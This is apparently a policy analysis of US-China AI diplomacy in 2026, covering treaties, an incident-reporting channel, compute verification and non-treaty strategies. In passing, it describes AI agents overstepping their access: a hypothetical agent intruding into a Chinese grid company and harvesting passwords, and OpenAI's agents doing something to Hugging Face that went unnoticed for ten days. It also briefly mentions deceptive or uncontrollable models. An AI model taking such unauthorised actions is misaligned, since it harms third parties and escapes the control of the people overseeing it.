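Testing whether a narrow lead causes war would require a different kind of game. Researchers could give many teams the same crisis and change only the American lead, telling half the teams it was three months and the other half 18 months. If war broke out in 40 percent of the games with one lead and 20 percent with the other, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Those 160 or so games would take a lot of officials' time, but RAND says it has already run more than that.

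## What does the lack of a treaty change, and what could take its place?

Rival teams in the game *Intelligence Rising* often reached agreements that didn't last. The United States and China have also made several agreements about AI, but none limits what either country may build or gives either a way to check on the other.

### Agreements already made

The most specific agreement is that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this when they met in Lima in November 2024. Each government published it in its own account of the meeting, but they did not sign a treaty or arrange inspections.

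The closest thing to a general AI treaty is a Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. China has not signed it, and the United States has signed but not ratified it, so neither country is bound. Even if both countries joined, the convention would barely affect their military rivalry, because it excludes national defence and lets governments exempt work that protects national security.

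Four international declarations cover military AI, and all of them are voluntary.

| Declaration | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not join |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Declaration at A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

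Only the first has the support of both countries, and it consists mostly of general principles. Just 35 of the 85 countries at the meeting in Spain signed.

In November 2026 China's foreign minister and his Dutch counterpart called for multilateral governance of military AI, with a role for the United Nations, according to Elbalad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي* (2026). Beijing gives up little by supporting international rules before anyone has drafted them.

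### The talks of 2026

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced a formal dialogue with the United States on AI governance (South China Morning Post, *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*, 2026). The United States initially made no similar announcement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the first round in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls it the countries' first AI dialogue, though Biden's officials had held one round with Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

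Later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The texts match closely, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The White House had said both sides agreed to use Trump's term.

Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that the governments have not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Analysts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an alert might follow whenever an AI agent accessed websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan expected the governments to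 focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

The choice of threshold could decide whether the channel helps in a crisis. In the imagined intrusion into a Fujian electricity company, an American agent collected passwords and mapped the grid but damaged nothing. Washington would have to warn Beijing under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's. Beijing would be more likely to suspect an attack if it found the agent before Washington warned it.

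In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would be new, and it would give away fairly little, because a company can explain how it tests whether a model will deceive its users without revealing how it built the model.

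The presidents then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, The Straits Times reported. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said only that the countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. It did not mention military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

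The agreement Bessent described covers more than the one from 2024, but its meaning is less clear. If a commander approves an operation at six in the morning and software then picks 400 targets by noon, one government could say that a human was involved, while the other could say that a human should have approved each target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

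On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The announcement was still a notable change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also agreed to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

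The dialogue was due to meet again on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). There seems to be no public account of whether it met or decided anything.

### What a treaty could add

A treaty could define the events that require a warning. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and of any unidentified objects detected by their warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war. An AI treaty might give each country 24 hours to report that an agent had entered the other's networks. But a government can only report what it knows, and OpenAI took ten days to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Triolo therefore thinks each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents.

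Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each government has to guess which project would provoke sabotage. Agreed limits on AI development would also reduce this uncertainty. A treaty could, for example, bar companies from letting AI run their research without human supervision. Beijing would then have less reason to be alarmed by an ordinary new model, and Washington would know what was likely to provoke a response.

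Verification would make restraint less risky. In the earlier example based on Abraham and colleagues' model, with a shared cost of 20, a country that keeps a steady pace ends up 8 better off than if it accelerates when its rival is also steady, but 12 worse off when its rival accelerates. A steady pace is therefore the better choice only if the country is more than 60 percent sure that its rival will keep one too.

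A government that saw a 50 percent chance that its rival was keeping to an agreement would race, but evidence that raised the chance to 70 percent would change its decision. Inspections could therefore be useful even if they left a 30 percent chance that the rival was cheating.

If racing were less dangerous, inspections alone would not be enough, and cheating would also have to carry a penalty. In the version where accelerating reduces each country's payoff by only 5, a country gains 7 by accelerating while its rival holds back. The penalty must then be more than 14 if inspectors would catch cheating half the time, but 8 is enough if they would catch it nine times in ten.

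A treaty could also ease the commitment problem by adding a penalty for breaking a promise. In the earlier example of preventive attack, the rising state promises its rival a share worth 2.7 but can later cut it to 0.8 and gain 1.9. The promise becomes believable if the rising state would lose more than 1.9 in trade or support from allies by breaking it. Other countries might hesitate to impose such a penalty on the United States or China, since most of them depend on one or both.

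A limit on the rising state's strength would be more dependable. In the same example, the declining state has no reason to attack if its chance of winning stays above about 39 percent. A cap on American data centres could reassure China if the United States needed a year or more to exceed it, because China would have time to notice and respond. But treaties usually let their members leave. The United States gave six months' notice before it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and its lead in AI is only about that long.

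Limits on AI would not settle the dispute over Taiwan, but they might prevent a crisis over the island from coinciding with a panic about AI.

### Why a treaty may be out of reach

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when a technology is widely used in the economy and the armed forces and its civilian and military uses look alike. Frontier AI meets both conditions. Two data centres with the same chips look identical from outside, even if one is used to answer customers' questions and the other to plan air raids. To tell them apart, inspectors might have to examine the models and data, and what they learned could help their own country copy the models or attack the networks.

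This objection is serious when the lead is narrow. A Chinese inspector who learned how an American laboratory trained its latest model might eliminate a six-month lead in one visit. American companies are spending heavily to prevent distillation, so they would probably not welcome inspectors who could see far more than a distiller can.

A treaty could avoid the need to distinguish civilian from military AI by limiting the size of every training run. Inspectors would then need to know how much compute a data centre used, but not what for. The limit would also slow commercial AI, including systems for medicine or education that pose no threat.

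The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that China would cheat. China's record gives this argument some weight. In 2015 Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would steal business secrets through hacking for commercial gain. By 2018 a senior US National Security Agency official was saying that China had broken the agreement. But that agreement had no inspections. China accepts international inspectors at its chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it doesn't reject intrusive verification on principle.

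The two countries would also face different risks of having a secret project exposed. An American engineer who discovered one could tell Congress or a newspaper, while a Chinese engineer might go to prison for revealing one. But China has much less compute, so a secret project using 100,000 advanced chips would take a larger share of its supply, and the missing chips would be easier to notice.

Even two honest governments would struggle to agree on limits for compute. An equal limit would remove most of the American advantage, while a limit proportional to what each country has now would make that advantage permanent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 took the second approach, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five it allowed the United States or Britain. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave.

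Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates talks. China has little reason to accept permanent second place while it expects to do better. McGuire thought the modest results of September might be about as much as the relationship could support.

The politics were also unpromising in late 2026. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A treaty also needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese government advisory committee on AI, said China should not restrict AI development out of fear. But he would accept limits on systems that could exceed their design parameters or change their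 own goals, according to SIA.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* (2026). That exception might be the easiest place to start negotiating, because neither government gains from an AI system it can't control.

Negotiations might also be too slow. The first American–Soviet talks on limiting long-range missiles lasted two and a half years. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 180-fold in that time, and the negotiated limits could be written for obsolete systems.

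### Could inspectors check the use of compute?

Researchers who favour an agreement have tried to design inspections that reveal how a country uses its chips without exposing its models. Yonadav Shavit proposed one method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so that inspectors know how many each country has and where they are.
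2. Each chip occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. The fingerprint identifies the weights but can't be turned back into them.
3. The developer keeps records of each training run, including intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and check that the developer's records account for them. They can repeat short parts of the training to test whether the records are genuine.

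Inspectors may need to check only a small sample of chips. If a forbidden training run used 5 percent of a country's declared chips, inspectors who checked 60 at random would have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that the run had used.

Sampling declared chips won't reveal chips that a government has hidden. A large data centre would still be hard to conceal, because 100,000 advanced chips and their cooling need around 150 megawatts, about as much electricity as 125,000 American homes use. Satellites might detect the building, the power lines or the heat. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed halved every eight months, roughly the historical rate, the same project would need only 12,500 chips and 19 megawatts two years later.

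*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent approaches that inspectors could use, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A country that cheated would have to evade several of them at once. If three methods each had a 50 percent chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all three would miss it one time in eight.

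Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of this equipment doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested. Millions of chips are already in use without it. China would also have to put it in Huawei's chips, and each side would have to trust hardware that the other might have tampered with. Inspectors could begin by counting chips and staying on site at the largest data centres, but they would learn much less about what the chips were doing.

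So Vaynman and Volpe's objection looks stronger for the next year or two than for later. Research on verification could weaken it, and either government can fund that research without waiting for the other. The cheating argument is harder to answer, because the consequences of cheating depend on the size of the lead. If six months of secret work could put China ahead, inspectors would have to detect it within weeks.

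### Four possible substitutes

Vaynman and Volpe and researchers at RAND have suggested four approaches that don't depend on a treaty. Some still need Chinese cooperation, and some would work only if the United States were further ahead. The table gives a rough judgement of each, with separate entries for Mueller's three ways to avert an attack and for cartels with and without China.

| Approach | Needs Chinese cooperation? | Likely to hold in a crisis? | Needs a wider American lead? |
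|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller: protect AI facilities | No | Yes | No |
| Mueller: threaten retaliation | No | Against open attack, but not reliably against sabotage | No |
| Mueller: reassure by sharing AI | Yes | No | Probably |
| Mazarr: Resilient Equilibrium | Some | Partly | No |
| Frelinger and Mueller: AGI Rideout | No | Yes | No |
| Vaynman and Volpe: cartel with China | Yes | Unlikely | No |
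| Vaynman and Volpe: cartel without China | No | Depends on allies | Yes |

### Protect, threaten or reassure

Protection is the most dependable of Mueller's three methods because it works whoever the attacker is. A spare data centre is useful after Chinese sabotage, a criminal attack or a fire. Protection also makes retaliation less urgent, because a president who has lost a tenth of the country's AI capacity can wait for investigators more easily than one who has lost half.

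Hardening data centres gives China less to gain from attacking them. Better protection for model weights has a more mixed effect, because stealing a model is one way for China to keep up without destroying anything. If American companies stopped all theft and distillation, Beijing might have to choose between falling behind and sabotage. The United States still has good reasons to protect the weights, including keeping them from terrorists, but it should expect this to make China more anxious.

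A country can threaten retaliation without any lead in AI, but such threats work better against missile strikes than against covert sabotage. After a suspected cyberattack, a president who had made such a threat might have to choose between punishing China on weak evidence and appearing to have bluffed.

Mueller's third method, reassuring the rival by sharing the technology, addresses the fear behind a preventive attack more directly than protection or threats do, but it is also the hardest to carry out with a narrow lead. If the United States were two years ahead, it could share last year's model and stay well ahead, but with a six-month lead it would have to share something close to its best model, because China would soon match anything older.

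American policy in late 2026 did not favor sharing. The day after he returned from Shenzhen, Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and could accept selling none. During a quarantine of Taiwan, Congress would almost certainly demand an end to any sharing, so China couldn't count on the offer when it was most afraid.

The United States could offer smaller reassurances, such as promising to keep AI agents out of Chinese nuclear command networks and requiring its laboratories to block access to such networks during tests. China could not fully verify compliance, but the United States would give up little unless it was planning a disarming strike, which looks extremely unlikely to work.

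### Living with a rival's AI

Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" would rest on each country's ability to withstand what the other's AI can do, and neither would have to stop the other from building it. This fits his expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, which would give both sides time to adapt. Unlike the sabotage strategy, his approach does not require either country to leave its AI projects exposed.

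Relying on defences suits a narrow lead because countries with similar AI can develop similar defences. Some defences also spread without an agreement. If an American model finds a flaw in software that both countries use, the published fix protects Chinese users too.

But the United States would have to accept that some Chinese resilience is good for American security. For example, if Chinese leaders were confident that their nuclear missiles would survive an attack, they would have less reason to prepare a hurried launch. Many in Washington would still see every new missile or hardened data centre as a threat, and it would be hard to argue otherwise during a crisis. The approach therefore depends on both the defences and what each government believes about its own weaknesses.

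Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy requires less of China. The name comes from nuclear planning, where riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. The United States would prepare to withstand AI-enabled weapons and disruption whether it reached AGI before or after its rivals. Backup power, spare electrical transformers and hospital systems that work offline would fit this approach.

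These preparations would be worth at least as much if China turned out to be level with the United States or ahead, so their value does not depend on estimating the American lead correctly. They would also help against accidents, because a stray AI agent that disrupts a power grid is less likely to cause an international crisis if the grid recovers within hours.

The strategy is little use against an AI system that has escaped everyone's control, and it could also worry China. Chinese planners might think a country with hardened data centres and a well-protected power grid was preparing to build superintelligence and survive the response. The United States could reduce this suspicion by spending first on civilian services, because that spending is hard to mistake for preparation to attack.

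### A cartel of states and firms

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that the states and firms leading in AI could form a cartel. Members of an oil cartel agree to limit how much they sell. An AI cartel could similarly restrict who gets the most powerful systems and share the benefits among its members. A member that broke the rules might lose access to chips, models or customers. Companies would have to take part because they, not governments, own most of the technology.

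Limits on nuclear exports are a partial precedent for cooperation without a treaty. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The next year, the United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters began meeting in London to agree on common limits. The superpowers cooperated despite the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. Washington and Beijing similarly share an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals.

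A cartel that included China would require large changes from both governments. The strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight, and nobody can restrict a model that anyone can download, so Beijing would have to stop its companies from publishing the weights. In return, it would probably want the United States to relax its chip controls, which exist to hold China back. A war scare would give each government a strong reason to pull its companies out of the cartel.

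A cartel without China would look much like today's export controls with more members and stricter rules. It could keep a new ability scarce only until Chinese companies reproduced it, which would take six to nine months at the pace of late 2026. With a lead of several years, the same cartel could do much more.

Its members might not comply either. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes essential chipmaking machines, and the Dutch foreign minister has rejected a proposed American law that would tighten limits on selling such equipment to China. American companies have conflicting interests too. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to withhold certain models from the market, they might also need an exemption from competition law.

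### When relations break down

China has often cut off contact when relations got worse. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, Beijing cancelled several military talks. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Contact through an AI incident channel might also stop in the kind of crisis where the governments need it.

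The AI channel could be more durable because economic officials run it. Bessent and He also handle trade, and their governments kept negotiating through the tariff fight of 2025. But officials who deal with tariffs may not be able to reach a naval commander or a missile unit quickly. Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders at once. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but only if it protected sensitive information.

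If technical staff on both sides exchanged reports about minor intrusions every month, they would know whom to call and what a normal report looked like. Chinese officials could also compare a new American report with past ones. If the United States had a record of admitting small accidents, Beijing would be more likely to believe its report of a large one, though the record would not prove that report true.

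Protection and resilience would be the most reliable measures once the two governments stopped talking, because neither requires a response from the other side. Both take years to build, so a government that had neglected them before a crisis would have few options besides threats.
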